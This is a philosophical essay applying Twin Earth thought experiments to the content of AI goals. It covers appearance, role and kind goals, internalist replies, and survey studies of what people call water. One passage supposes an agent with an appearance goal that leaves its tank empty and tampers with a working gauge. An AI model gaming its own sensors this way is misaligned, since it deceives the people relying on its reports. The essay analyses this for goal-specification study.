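# Twin Earth cases and the content of AI goals

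## What it means for a goal to be about something

A Twin Earth case is a thought experiment that asks whether two thinkers who are exactly alike on the inside, but live in different surroundings, think about and want the same things. In the best-known version, from 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps has the chemical structure XYZ instead of H2O. He argued that a person on Earth and her exact counterpart on Twin Earth refer to different substances when they use the word "water". Other philosophers soon extended the argument from words to beliefs and desires.

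The puzzle extends to artificial intelligence without much adjustment. Suppose engineers build a system with the goal of keeping a reservoir full of water, and the only water it has ever encountered is H2O. Would a reservoir of XYZ satisfy that goal? Now suppose a second system is identical to the first in every internal detail but has operated only around XYZ. Do the two have the same goal? Both answers depend on what it means for a goal to be about water. Philosophers of mind have a fairly settled vocabulary for discussing that question, though they agree on little else about it.

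### Content and extension

The content of a belief or a goal is what it is about. For example, the belief that the tank contains water represents the world as being a certain way, and it is true if the world is that way. This account comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, which describes "content" as a deliberately vague term, a rough synonym for "meaning".

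A goal can have the same content as a belief. A robot's goal that a tank contain water would be satisfied in the same circumstances that would make the belief that the tank contains water true. The content of a goal is given by the conditions that would satisfy it. The goal and the belief differ in the attitude the robot takes toward that content. David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system that believes a war has occurred is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

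A short English sentence usually leaves much of a goal's content unstated. It may not settle, for example, whether brine, ice or XYZ in the tank counts as water. A full statement would settle every such case, including those the system's builders never considered.

The extension of a word or concept is the set of things it applies to. The extension of "water" includes the Pacific, last night's rain and the water in a kettle. Two concepts can have nearly the same extension and still differ in content. On Earth, "H2O" and "the clear liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes" apply to much the same stuff, and an agent might never encounter a lake of anything else. But XYZ, the liquid that fills the lakes on Twin Earth, would satisfy a goal built from the description and not one built from the chemical formula. A Twin Earth case describes surroundings in which the two concepts apply to different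 things.

### The sense in which an AI system has goals

Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because they are attitudes towards a proposition, such as the proposition that it is raining. Many philosophers would object that AI systems have no beliefs or desires, because only a mind can have them and no AI system has a mind. Others give more specific grounds, such as that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding.

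Chalmers avoids the dispute by using a looser notion, "generalized propositional attitudes", which need neither a mind behind them nor an object with the structure of a sentence. A mouse's map-like representation of places counts as one. So does the state of a thermostat, which on his account plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that the temperature is 70. Goals in this sense are easy to have, and Chalmers concedes that it takes some work to define the exact conditions for having one. The loose notion is still useful in explanation, since anyone who knows the thermostat's goal and its current reading can predict that the heating will come on. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he similarly credits language models with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

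The loosening may not be necessary for some AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reviews the leading theories of belief and desire and finds that most of them don't require consciousness. On Robert Stalnaker's account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The paper's test case is a group of simulated characters in a virtual town. A language model does each character's reasoning, and a file holds the character's memories and aims in plain English. One character aimed to plan a Valentine's Day party, and it went round the town inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like. It desired the party on Stalnaker's account, but not on a theory that ties desire to pleasure, assuming it could feel nothing.

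Even if we grant that a system has a goal, the content of that goal can remain open. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat in a freezing room, the heating goes off. On one description, the thermostat's goal is for the room to be at 70 degrees, and it has failed because it misrepresents the temperature. On another, its goal is for its own sensor to read 70, and it has succeeded. Stalnaker's formula does not determine which description is right, since either goal, paired with a suitable belief, would lead the thermostat to switch the heating on and off in the same way.

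### Duplicates, wide content and narrow content

An intrinsic property is one that does not depend on a thing's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a penny. Its shape is intrinsic, but being in someone's pocket is not, because an exact copy would have the same shape but could be somewhere else. An intrinsic duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties. An intrinsic duplicate of an AI system would be a second machine in the same physical state, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), memory and current activity. Engineers routinely make close approximations by copying trained systems.

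Content is narrow if internal states alone determine it, so that intrinsic duplicates share it in any environment. It is wide, or broad, if it depends partly on the environment, so that duplicates can differ in it. Internalists hold that ordinary content is narrow, and externalists hold that it is wide. A compromise view is that many states have both kinds of content.

Many properties depend on the surroundings in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives the example of a mosquito bite. A surgeon could make a mark on the skin that is internally identical to a bite, but it would not be a bite because no mosquito made it. The encyclopedia's *Externalism About the Mind* gives the example of sunburn. A skin condition is sunburn only if the sun produced it, yet the sunburn is on the skin. Similarly, an externalist about goals can agree that an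 agent's goal is located entirely in its circuits and still hold that which goal it is depends on what lies outside them.

Internalists can agree that the environment causes goals, just as radiation can cause cancer even though having cancer is an internal condition. Both sides accept that training shapes an AI system's goals. They disagree about whether a second system that reached the same internal state while surrounded by different things would have the same goal.

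Chalmers would like researchers to build tools that log an AI system's beliefs and goals as they arise. He notes that if externalism is right, such a tool needs facts about the system's environment as well as its computations. When those facts are missing, he suggests, an interpreter can usually replace "water" with "the clear liquid around here" and still explain the system almost as well. That seems right while the system stays in one environment, but the substitution is less safe if the system moves to Twin Earth. There, "the clear liquid around here" may come to refer to XYZ, while a goal about water in Putnam's sense still concerns H2O.

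### Four things a goal can be directed at

Suppose the designers of the reservoir system tell us only that it "values water". That could mean at least four things.

The system might have an *appearance goal*, a goal that is satisfied as long as things seem a certain way to the agent. If the goal is that the cameras and probes show a full reservoir, then feeding those instruments a perfect illusion of water satisfies it even when the reservoir is empty.

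The AI might instead have a *role goal*, which anything that does a certain job will satisfy. The watery role is the observable job that water does as the clear liquid that falls as rain, fills lakes and quenches thirst. XYZ does this whole job, so it satisfies the goal. A perfect illusion of water does not, because it only looks like water and nobody can drink it.

Only members of one kind satisfy a *kind goal*. Water is a natural kind, a class of things with a common underlying nature that explains their observable properties. For water, that nature is being H2O. XYZ plays the same role as water but is a different kind of stuff, so a reservoir of XYZ contains nothing that satisfies a kind goal about water.

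A *particular goal* can be satisfied by only one individual thing. Suppose a museum's system has the goal of preserving the water in a certain flask, which an expedition brought back from an Antarctic lake. If a cleaner empties the flask and refills it with chemically identical water, the system has failed. English tends not to distinguish particular goals clearly from kind goals. "It wants a glass of water" normally means that any glass of water would do, but it can also mean that it wants a specific glass, such as the one on the windowsill.

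The four goals are not ordered so that meeting one means meeting all those before it. Muddy H2O satisfies a kind goal, but it neither looks like drinking water nor can be used as drinking water. A full lake in front of a broken camera satisfies a role goal and a kind goal but not an appearance goal. In ordinary conditions, though, where an agent's instruments work and H2O is the only drinkable liquid it has encountered, it will behave in much the same way whether its goal concerns appearance, role or kind.

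### What fixes the content, and what the goal is directed at

Twin Earth cases involving AI raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the agent's internal states alone fix the content of its goal, or whether its environment also helps fix it. The second is whether the goal is directed at the agent's own inputs or at the world. A sentence such as "the agent's goal depends only on its internal states" can answer either question. It may mean that internal states alone determine which goal the agent has, or that the goal is satisfied as soon as the agent's internal states are right, whatever is going on outside. Neither claim implies the other, so four combinations are possible.

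| | Directed at the agent's own inputs | Directed at the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow content** (the inside alone fixes it) | That my instruments report a full reservoir | That the reservoir hold a clear liquid that quenches thirst, whatever its chemistry |
| **Wide content** (the inside and the environment fix it) | That this one sensor, on the north wall, read "full" | That the reservoir hold water, which is H2O for a system on Earth and XYZ for its duplicate on Twin Earth |

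The goal about a clear, thirst-quenching liquid has a narrow content, because duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth would share it. That content still concerns the world, because only liquid in the reservoir satisfies the goal, so fooling the instruments would not achieve it. It is disputed whether the content is really narrow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two doubts about descriptions of this sort. The philosopher Tyler Burge, a leading externalist, holds that his arguments cover every concept that people apply by observation, which would include "clear". "Liquid" may also be a term whose meaning depends on the surroundings.

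More abstract contents are better candidates for narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it is difficult to imagine duplicates where only one believes that something exists, so the goal that there be something rather than nothing is a safer example, though a less substantial one. Donald Davidson would reject even that example, since he held that all content is wide. His view would remove the top row of the table, but the difference between its columns would remain.

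The goal about the north-wall sensor has wide content and concerns the system's inputs. Its content is wide because attitudes about one particular thing depend on that thing. A duplicate system in another town, in the same internal state but wired to a different sensor, has a goal about that other sensor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Gareth Evans and John McDowell went further, holding that a person who seems to be thinking about an object in front of her, when no such object is there, has only a "mock thought". By the same reasoning, a duplicate whose wires led to nothing would have only a mock goal. The north-wall system's goal is not about water, so if the sensor jams at "full", the goal is satisfied even when the reservoir is dry. Even if externalism is true of a system's goals, then, an illusion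 may still satisfy them.

The content of the appearance goal in the table counts as narrow only if "my instruments" contributes the same thing to both duplicates' goals, even though each has its own instruments. Theorists of narrow content make this precise with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked individual and time.

An agent has only its inputs to go on, but it doesn't follow that its goals are about its inputs. The pleasure theory of desire illustrates why. On that theory, a person desires rain if she is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to her that it is raining. The appearance of rain causes the pleasure, but she desires the rain itself. AI researchers draw the same distinction formally, between utility functions that score an agent's own record of inputs and actions and utility functions that score the state of the world.

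The two questions also need different tests. Feeding an agent false inputs can help show whether its goal is directed at those inputs or at the world. Moving an agent from Earth to Twin Earth can help show whether it has a role goal or a kind goal, but it reveals little about what fixes the goal's content, because the agent keeps its history. Testing that requires comparing two duplicates, one that acquired its concepts among H2O and one that acquired them among XYZ.

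## Water on two planets

### Putnam's argument

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, described a similar pair, but of people, to make a point about words. He argued against two assumptions that he thought philosophers had long made together. The first is that knowing what a word means is being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. If both are true, a word must apply to the same things for any two people in the same psychological state.

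Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet with XYZ in its lakes. Some of its inhabitants speak English, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from H2O by looking at it or drinking it. A spaceship crew from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same thing there as at home. After analysing a sample, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemical structure of the local liquid. Oscar is an ordinary English speaker on Earth. His counterpart on Twin Earth has the same feelings and inner speech, and each believes the same things about the liquid he calls "water". Yet Oscar's word applies to H2O and his twin's applies to XYZ, as their descendants' words do, though scientists on the two planets would have needed about fifty years to find this out. Because the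 twins' psychological states match while the extensions of their words differ, Putnam concludes that the psychological state can't fix the extension, and so "meanings" just "ain't in the head".

One objection is that in 1750 "water" applied to any clear, drinkable liquid and only narrowed to H2O after chemists discovered its composition. Putnam replies that a speaker can explain the word by pointing to a glass and saying that this liquid is water. Anything else is then water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass, provided the glass holds what most speakers have been calling water and not, say, gin. Two samples are the same liquid if they share their important physical properties, and finding out whether they do can take a great deal of research. Someone in 1750 who called a flask of XYZ from Twin Earth "water" was therefore making a mistake, even though nobody alive could have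 corrected it.

On this account, what "water" refers to depends on what was in the lakes. Putnam says that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, just as "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have the same texture but different chemistry. If the lakes had held various liquids with no underlying structure in common, "water" would have referred to any liquid with the right surface features.

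### From words to thoughts and desires

Putnam allowed that the twins had the same thoughts. The philosopher Colin McGinn objected in 1977 that Putnam should have extended his conclusion from words to beliefs. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, agreed, but he thought McGinn's argument showed only that the twins' beliefs are about different stuff, which can happen without any difference in how a person thinks. In Burge's example, Alfred believes of an apple that it is wholesome. If we swap the apple for one that looks identical but is rotten inside, his belief changes from true to false, but he still thinks of the apple in front of him in the same way.

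Burge wanted the stronger conclusion that the twins differ in what they think. His twins live after the discovery of chemistry but have never heard of it. Adam, on Earth, thinks the words "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope", and his counterpart thinks the same words. Adam is hoping for water, but Burge argues that his counterpart is not, for two reasons. First, the counterpart has never come across water or met anyone who has, and nobody on his planet has a word for it, so it would be a mystery how he acquired the concept. Second, if the counterpart's thoughts did involve the concept of water, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, such as "that is water". The two men's beliefs fit their surroundings equally well, so there is no reason to count one man's true and the other's false.

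A hope is close to a desire, and Burge's second reason applies to desires too if we replace truth with satisfaction. Suppose both men are thirsty, want what they call "water", and drink from the nearest stream. If the counterpart's desire were for H2O, drinking would not satisfy it, and no one on Twin Earth would ever have satisfied a desire for a drink of "water". It is more natural to say that he wanted the liquid he got. If so, two men who are alike on the inside want different things.

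### Two water agents

Strictly speaking, though, the two men are not alike on the inside, because human bodies are mostly water and Oscar's twin must be mostly XYZ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam's other examples avoid this flaw. In one of them, Twin Earth's pots are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum", so the twins' bodies can be exactly alike. In *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, Chalmers keeps the water example but describes the twins as functional duplicates. They have the same brain organisation and the same experiences but are made of different matter.

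A machine on Earth can have an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. Suppose engineers on Earth build the Earth agent, an air-cooled controller made of silicon, copper and plastic, and train it to store water using a camera, a set of valves and a tank-level gauge. Its training includes nothing about chemistry. Engineers on Twin Earth build and train the Twin agent in the same way. Because XYZ produces the same images and readings as H2O at every step, the two agents end up with the same weights and memory. If Putnam's account of "water" applies to their goals, the Earth agent's goal is to store H2O and the Twin agent's goal is to store XYZ.

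It isn't obvious that the account fits, because everything the Earth agent met in training was both H2O and a clear liquid that fills lakes. The philosopher Frank Jackson makes the same point about people in *Narrow Content and Representation*: they have interacted with watery stuff just as much as with H2O. If the Earth agent has a role goal, XYZ satisfies it, and the Twin agent has the same goal. So the Twin Earth argument separates the agents' goals only if something makes them kind goals.

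For people, Putnam says, that something is an intention to use the word for whatever shares the nature of the normal samples. He imagines showing Archimedes a piece of metal that Greek tests could not have distinguished from gold, then melting it so that it separates into two metals. Archimedes would see that it behaved differently from the rest of what he called gold, and Putnam thinks he would conclude that it might not be gold, even without a theory to explain why. We could run a similar test on the Earth agent. Suppose it learns that a new liquid boils at a different temperature from the liquid it trained on. If it then stops counting the new liquid towards its target, even though people can still drink it, that is some evidence of a kind goal.

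### One choice, scored three ways

Suppose the Earth agent can choose among four states for its tank. The tank can hold 10 litres of XYZ, 6 litres of clear liquid H2O, or steam that would condense to 8 litres of H2O, or it can be empty with a broken gauge that reads 12. A working gauge measures only the level of liquid, so it reads zero for steam.

| Option | Appearance goal: gauge reading | Role goal: litres now doing water's job | Kind goal: litres of H2O in any state |
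|---|---|---|---|
| 10 litres of XYZ | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 litres of clear liquid H2O | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Steam from 8 litres of H2O | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Empty tank, broken gauge | 12 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the appearance goal leaves the tank empty and would also have a reason to tamper with a working gauge. An agent with the role goal takes the XYZ, and one with the kind goal takes the steam.

None of them takes the 6 litres of clear H2O, although many engineers would probably have called it the safe choice. An agent would choose it if its goal required both the right chemistry and a liquid that was ready to drink. Putnam notes that "water" can work this way too. We normally require water to be liquid, but we sometimes speak of the water in the air. If the agent cares about what the tank will hold once the steam has condensed, the steam scores 8 on both the role goal and the combined goal. The role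 agent still prefers the XYZ, but an agent with the combined goal now prefers the steam.

In the table, the agent knows what is in each tank. An agent trained without any chemistry might not know, but a kind goal can still guide it. Suppose the 10 litres carry no label, and the agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they are the liquid it trained on. Their expected score is 9, so it prefers them to the steam, which is certain to score 8. If a test could identify the liquid, the agent would take the 10 litres nine times out of ten and the steam otherwise, for an expected score of 9.8. It should therefore give up as much as 0.8 litres for the test. A role agent that is already sure people can drink the liquid should give up nothing for it.

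The Twin agent is now offered the same unlabelled tank. Because it is a duplicate of the Earth agent, the two will make the same choice if they receive the same inputs. If both take the 10 litres and the liquid is XYZ, the Twin agent satisfies its kind goal and the Earth agent fails to satisfy its own, though neither notices a difference.

### Moving the agent

Suppose a ship carries the Earth agent to Twin Earth. "Store the stuff that does water's job" could now mean storing XYZ, the stuff that does the job wherever the agent is. It could also mean storing H2O, the stuff that did the job in the agent's context of acquisition, the environment where it acquired the goal.

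Putnam drew this distinction for the word "water", using possible worlds. On one theory, something in a world W is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff we would point to *in W*. On the other, it is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff we point to *in the actual world*. If a world has XYZ in its lakes, the first theory implies that water is XYZ there, while the second implies that the world has no water. Putnam thought the second theory was correct, which makes "water" what the philosopher Saul Kripke called a rigid term, one that refers to the same thing in every possible world.

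Suppose the Earth agent, now on Twin Earth, can store either 10 litres from a local lake or 6 litres of H2O that came with it on the ship. It stores the 10 litres from the lake under the local reading of its goal, and the 6 litres of H2O under the acquisition reading.

The acquisition reading seems to match how English speakers use "water". Putnam described water as stuff that is like the water "around here", which suggests the local reading, and Burge criticised him for it. If "water" meant the same liquid as the stuff we call "water" around here, visitors from Earth who called XYZ "water" after landing on Twin Earth would be right. By Putnam's own account, they would be wrong. But engineers don't have to copy English, and could build an agent with either goal.

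In this example, the agent would pursue the same liquid on the acquisition reading as it would with a kind goal about H2O, but the two goals are different. If an agent were trained where H2O and XYZ were both plentiful, its goal on the acquisition reading would cover both liquids, just as "jade" covers two minerals, while a kind goal about H2O would cover only H2O.

### Which goal designers should want

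The best argument for a kind goal is that hidden differences tend to matter eventually. XYZ is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures, but Putnam doesn't say how it behaves in a boiler. Methanol looks and smells much like the alcohol in drinks, but it can blind or kill people who drink it. A role goal is only as good as the designers' list of what water does, and nobody can write a complete list. If designers specify the kind, they get all its properties, including ones they have never thought about.

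The argument for a role goal starts from what people want water for. If they want it for drinking and irrigation, and XYZ serves both purposes, then a machine that refuses XYZ because it isn't H2O fails them. On Twin Earth, a machine with a kind goal, which accepts only H2O, would leave its tank empty beside a lake of XYZ. It could also store H2O contaminated with arsenic.

Putnam gives this side more support than his slogan suggests. He says that liquids are the same if they agree in important properties, and that importance depends on our interests. Structure is normally the important property, but not always, and a person may call XYZ "water" if she is using it as water. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), he says that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why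 he was translating. Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's view that kinds have essences. *Externalism without Essentialism*, a preprint, argues that without essences his externalism can't support his own verdict on Twin Earth.

A role goal that covers the future answers much of the argument from hidden differences. An agent that wants people to have drinkable water for the next ten years has good reason to test an unfamiliar liquid, keep it out of the main tank until it has the results, and prefer H2O if there is any doubt. It cares about chemistry as evidence of how the liquid will behave. The argument still applies where designers suspect that their list of jobs leaves something out, and they are usually right. For water, a long-term role goal that treats unfamiliar substances with caution seems the better choice, but it would be a worse choice for a jeweller's machine. Putnam remarks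 that it matters to most people that a gold wedding ring is really gold and doesn't just look it, so a role goal that accepted a perfect imitation would miss what customers care about.

### Internalist replies

All of this assumes that a goal can concern a substance's hidden nature even if the agent doesn't know what that nature is. Internalists can accept that, but they reject the claim that two duplicates could therefore have different goals.

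The linguist Noam Chomsky doubts that chemistry fixes what "water" applies to. A cup filled from the tap is a cup of water, and dipping a tea bag in it makes it a cup of tea. Suppose the water company puts tea in the reservoir as a purifier, and the tap delivers a liquid chemically indistinguishable from that cup of tea. Chomsky says that this liquid is still water, though it contains an impurity. The difference lies in where the liquid came from and what people were doing with it, so he concludes that our concept of water reflects human concerns that a chemical formula leaves out.

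The example is evidence against equating water with H2O in every context. It is a weaker objection to Putnam, who accepted that the word has many senses and that impurities matter in some contexts and not in others. It doesn't obviously help the internalist either, because the histories of the two cups are facts outside the speaker's head. The example is still useful to designers, because a formula that accepts or rejects liquids by their composition will treat the two cups alike, whatever the people drinking from them think.

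The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tim Crane considered another pair of duplicates, whose communities use the same word differently, and argued that they have the same contents because they have all the same dispositions to behave. His argument also applies to the water agents, which would open the same valves in response to the same readings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a related argument that we should compare the causal powers of two things in the same surroundings. An astronaut who can lift a hundred kilograms on the Moon isn't necessarily stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth. By the same reasoning, the agents don't differ just because one's valves release H2O and the other's release XYZ.

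Burge answers that we often classify things by what they do in their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ that pumps waste are different organs, even if a surgeon could swap one for the other. A defender of Putnam can add that dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. Archimedes was disposed to call the false gold "gold", and he would have been wrong, so what an agent would accept can differ from what would satisfy its goal. These answers show that we can reasonably distinguish between the agents' goals, but not that we must, since anyone predicting which valve will open can ignore the difference.

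Gabriel Segal starts with concepts that are meant to pick out a kind but fail to. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument, the environment contained no phlogiston to help fix the concept's content, yet people reasoned with the concept and acted on it. They would have made the same inferences whether or not phlogiston existed. Segal suggests that even a successful kind concept, such as water, therefore probably explains behaviour through its narrow content. In *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, he makes an exception for concepts of individual things, which he thinks have both wide and narrow contents. He could therefore accept that a goal about one particular flask has wide content while denying that a goal about water does.

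Suppose there is a third agent, trained where every lake was a mirage. It has the same weights as the other two and opens the same valves, so it is hard to believe that it has no goal. An externalist might say that it wants anything clear and drinkable, following Putnam's remark that surface features determine what a term applies to when there is no common hidden structure. But then identical machinery gives the Earth agent a kind goal and the third agent a role goal, which is strange. The externalist could instead say that a thinker can acquire a concept of a kind by theorising about it, without meeting any instances. That may work for phlogiston, since chemists had a theory of it, but the third agent has no theory of water. Besson, in *Empty Natural Kind Terms and Dry-Earth*, argues that externalists lack the resources to give empty kind terms any meaning, though she also doubts that Twin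 Earth is a useful setting for deciding the question. The case of the third agent seems to me the hardest internalist reply to answer.

Jackson objects that the Twin Earth story never gives us different contents. He considers four things "water" might mean. If it applies to any watery substance, or to any natural kind that is often watery, both twins' words cover both liquids. If it applies to *the* one kind that is often watery, it applies to nothing, since there are two such kinds, and an agent with that goal would score all four of its options at zero. Only the fourth reading, on which "water" means the watery kind that stands in a certain relation to the speaker, gives the twins' words different extensions.

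But on that reading, Jackson says, "water" works like "my head". If Jackson and his duplicate each believe there is an apple on his own head, one belief can be true and the other false, even though both take things to be the same way. Similarly, Oscar and his twin each believe that the watery kind around him is wet. Jackson compares people before modern chemistry to someone who hears a man on the telephone through a partition wall. If the speaker is Fred, the listener's belief is about Fred in one sense, but nothing in how the listener takes the world to be requires the speaker to be Fred.

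Burge would reject the fourth reading, because "water" doesn't change its extension when an English speaker travels. He would say that the twins have two different concepts, each acquired in the normal way from a different liquid. Jackson doubts that contact with the liquid can explain the difference. He imagines scientists on each planet who infer the existence of an undiscovered element from a gap in their periodic table. The two elements are different and never interact with anyone, yet each group is right about its own. He argues that the two beliefs differ only because each group is thinking about its own surroundings.

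For the water agents, this dispute is partly about how to count goals. Two runners who each want to win the same race want the same thing in Jackson's sense, but they can't both have it. Suppose the Earth agent and the Twin agent share one tank, each wants to fill it with the kind of liquid it trained on, and each has learned which liquid that was. The Earth agent will drain the XYZ to make room for H2O, and the Twin agent will do the reverse. Jackson can say they started with one goal held from two positions, and Burge can say they had two goals all along. Either way, nobody could have predicted the conflict from the machines' internal states at the end of training without also knowing what was in the lakes.

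## What people count as water

Engineers usually give an agent its goal in ordinary words, or train it on examples that people have labelled. If people apply the label "water" to XYZ, or to tea, an agent trained on their labels will probably learn to do the same. Putnam relied on his own sense of how English speakers would use the word, and most philosophers accepted his verdict that XYZ is not water. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have since asked other people, who agree with Putnam less than he expected.

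### Tea and salt water

The psychologist Barbara Malt (1994) tested a strong form of psychological essentialism, the tendency to believe that things have a hidden nature that makes them what they are. If people think that water's hidden nature is H2O, then how much H2O they believe a liquid contains should predict whether they call it "water". *Water Is Not H2O* reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates. In one, students estimated the percentage of H2O in various liquids. They put tea at 91 per cent and salt water at 83 per cent, although salt water counts as water and tea doesn't. They also thought most of the liquids they wouldn't call water were more than half H2O. Malt concluded that neither the presence of H2O nor its proportion accounts well for what people call water, and that a liquid's use, location and source may matter too.

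The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea and coffee really are water, and that we call them something else for conversational reasons, because more specific names are available. If she is right, a machine that fills a reservoir with tea has obeyed an order to store water, though no one giving that order would expect tea.

Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated Malt's experiments in Italy with laypeople and chemists. In one task, 45 laypeople and 46 chemists each estimated the percentage of H2O in 47 liquids, either ones that Italians call water or similar ones that they don't. Laypeople's estimates averaged 69 per cent for the waters and 51 per cent for the other liquids, while chemists' averaged 96 and 68 per cent. Even the chemists' estimates overlapped, with at least one of the other liquids at 96 per cent and at least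 one of the waters at 85. An agent that used a cut-off percentage would therefore misclassify some liquids, whatever the cut-off.

Laypeople and chemists both thought the most typical waters were the ones most central to human life. Adding estimated H2O content did not improve the prediction of laypeople's typicality ratings, and it raised the share of variation explained in the chemists' ratings only from 65 to 67 per cent. When the researchers asked 48 laypeople and 62 chemists whether certain sentences were acceptable, the two groups were equally likely to accept that a given water was "a type of water", but chemists were more likely to accept that the same liquid was "only partly water". A chemist and a layperson who give an AI agent the same instruction about water may therefore be giving it slightly different goals.

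### Twin Earth as a survey question

Nearly all these liquids contain H2O, so the studies show that the amount of H2O explains little about what people call water. They can't show whether people would call a liquid water if it contained no H2O. Researchers need cases like Putnam's to test that.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe's *Water Is and Is Not H2O* (2020) cites several earlier studies as evidence that hidden structure isn't people's only test for membership of a natural kind. One is *Essentialism, Word Use, and Concepts* (Braisby, Franks and Hampton, 1996). Another is by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009), although they presented their results as evidence for externalism in lay speakers' language use. The two interpretations are compatible, since hidden structure can matter a great deal without being all that matters. In an unpublished 2018 survey, Corcoran described a liquid, a metal and an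 animal that looked like water, gold and a tiger but had a different hidden structure. Asked whether these were water, gold and a tiger, people gave answers that averaged near the middle of the scale, but they fell into two separate groups, with few in the middle.

Tobia and colleagues suspected that many people would say both yes and no if the survey let them. They reused Corcoran's stories with 600 people recruited online, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension questions. Each person read one story and chose whether they agreed most that the liquid from Twin Earth is water, that it isn't, or that there is a sense in which it is water but "ultimately" also a sense in which it is not truly water at all. Other participants read about things that differed from water, gold or tigers in appearance as well as structure.

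| What the story described | Yes in one sense, no in another | It is one | It isn't one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like water, isn't H2O | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Looks like gold, has a different structure | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Looks like a tiger, has different genes | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Doesn't look like water, isn't H2O | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of the people who read Putnam's case chose his verdict. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed statement separately, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For things with the right appearance, the average rating was 4.7 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.4 for "there's a sense in which it isn't".

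These averages are only just above the midpoint, which is also the answer people give when they are unsure. The story itself has a more serious problem. It ends with scientists reporting that the liquid belongs to a different scientific category, but that the difference is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". That comes close to telling participants that the liquid is water for some purposes and not for others. Tobia and colleagues sensibly borrowed Corcoran's wording to avoid biasing the stories towards their own hypothesis, but the wording may have biased the answers anyway.

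Their next experiment is harder to explain this way, because everyone read the same story and only the setting changed. Some of the 456 participants read that a university had to provide students with water for a practical science test, and others read that a town banned people from making pools of water at home without approval. Those who read about the town agreed more strongly that the Twin Earth liquid was water. The researchers found the same pattern with genetically modified salmon, which 150 online participants and 193 graduate students were more willing to call "salmon" at a farmers' market than in a laboratory.

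The answers also vary between populations. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a study by Edouard Machery and others, who asked people in ten countries about a substance that looks, smells and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical structure. Indonesian and Indian participants gave less weight to the chemistry than Americans did, and people with more education gave it more weight than people with less. If an agent learns the word "water" from a sample of speakers, where it draws the boundary may therefore depend on who is in the sample.

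### Two senses or one

The answers may be mixed because "water" has two senses. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) argue that a natural kind term sometimes refers to whatever shares the nature of the original samples, as Putnam thought, and sometimes to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it, depending on the conversation. Tobia and colleagues lean towards a similar view and compare "water" with "book", which can mean either a bound object or the work printed in it.

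The alternative is that "water" has one sense, to which structure and appearance both contribute. In three experiments for *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä found that ordinary speakers treat both as central. Their judgements varied by degree with how closely a new sample resembled the familiar ones. On the one-sense view, XYZ is a borderline case. Tobia and colleagues admit that this could explain some of their results, because someone might say that a man of five foot eleven is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense, even though "tall" has only one sense. A one-sense theory can also explain the effect of setting if the setting changes how much weight each factor gets.

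A later study supports neither explanation. Haukioja and Jylkkä, with two new colleagues, gave 600 people stories about newly discovered samples with a familiar appearance but a different deep structure, and asked about them in three different ways. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) concludes that the answers didn't support the two-senses view and were consistent with Putnam's view that structure is the only test. The result is surprising because Haukioja and Jylkkä had earlier found that appearance mattered, and it suggests that people's answers depend a good deal on how the question is asked. The Twin Earth surveys do support the claim that structure matters at least somewhat. Even in the study by Tobia and colleagues, only about one person in five said that XYZ was simply water.

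The difference matters to an agent told to value water. Suppose the Earth agent faces its earlier choice again, between 10 litres of XYZ, 6 litres of clear H2O and steam from 8 litres of H2O. If "water" has two senses, the agent has to work out whether the speaker meant the chemical one, which favours the steam, or the everyday one, which favours the XYZ. If it thinks the two are equally likely and can't ask, the XYZ has an expected score of 5, the steam 4 and the clear H2O 6, so it should take the clear H2O. If it can ask, it will end up with 8 or 10, an average of 9, so it should be willing to give up to 3 litres to find out what the speaker meant.

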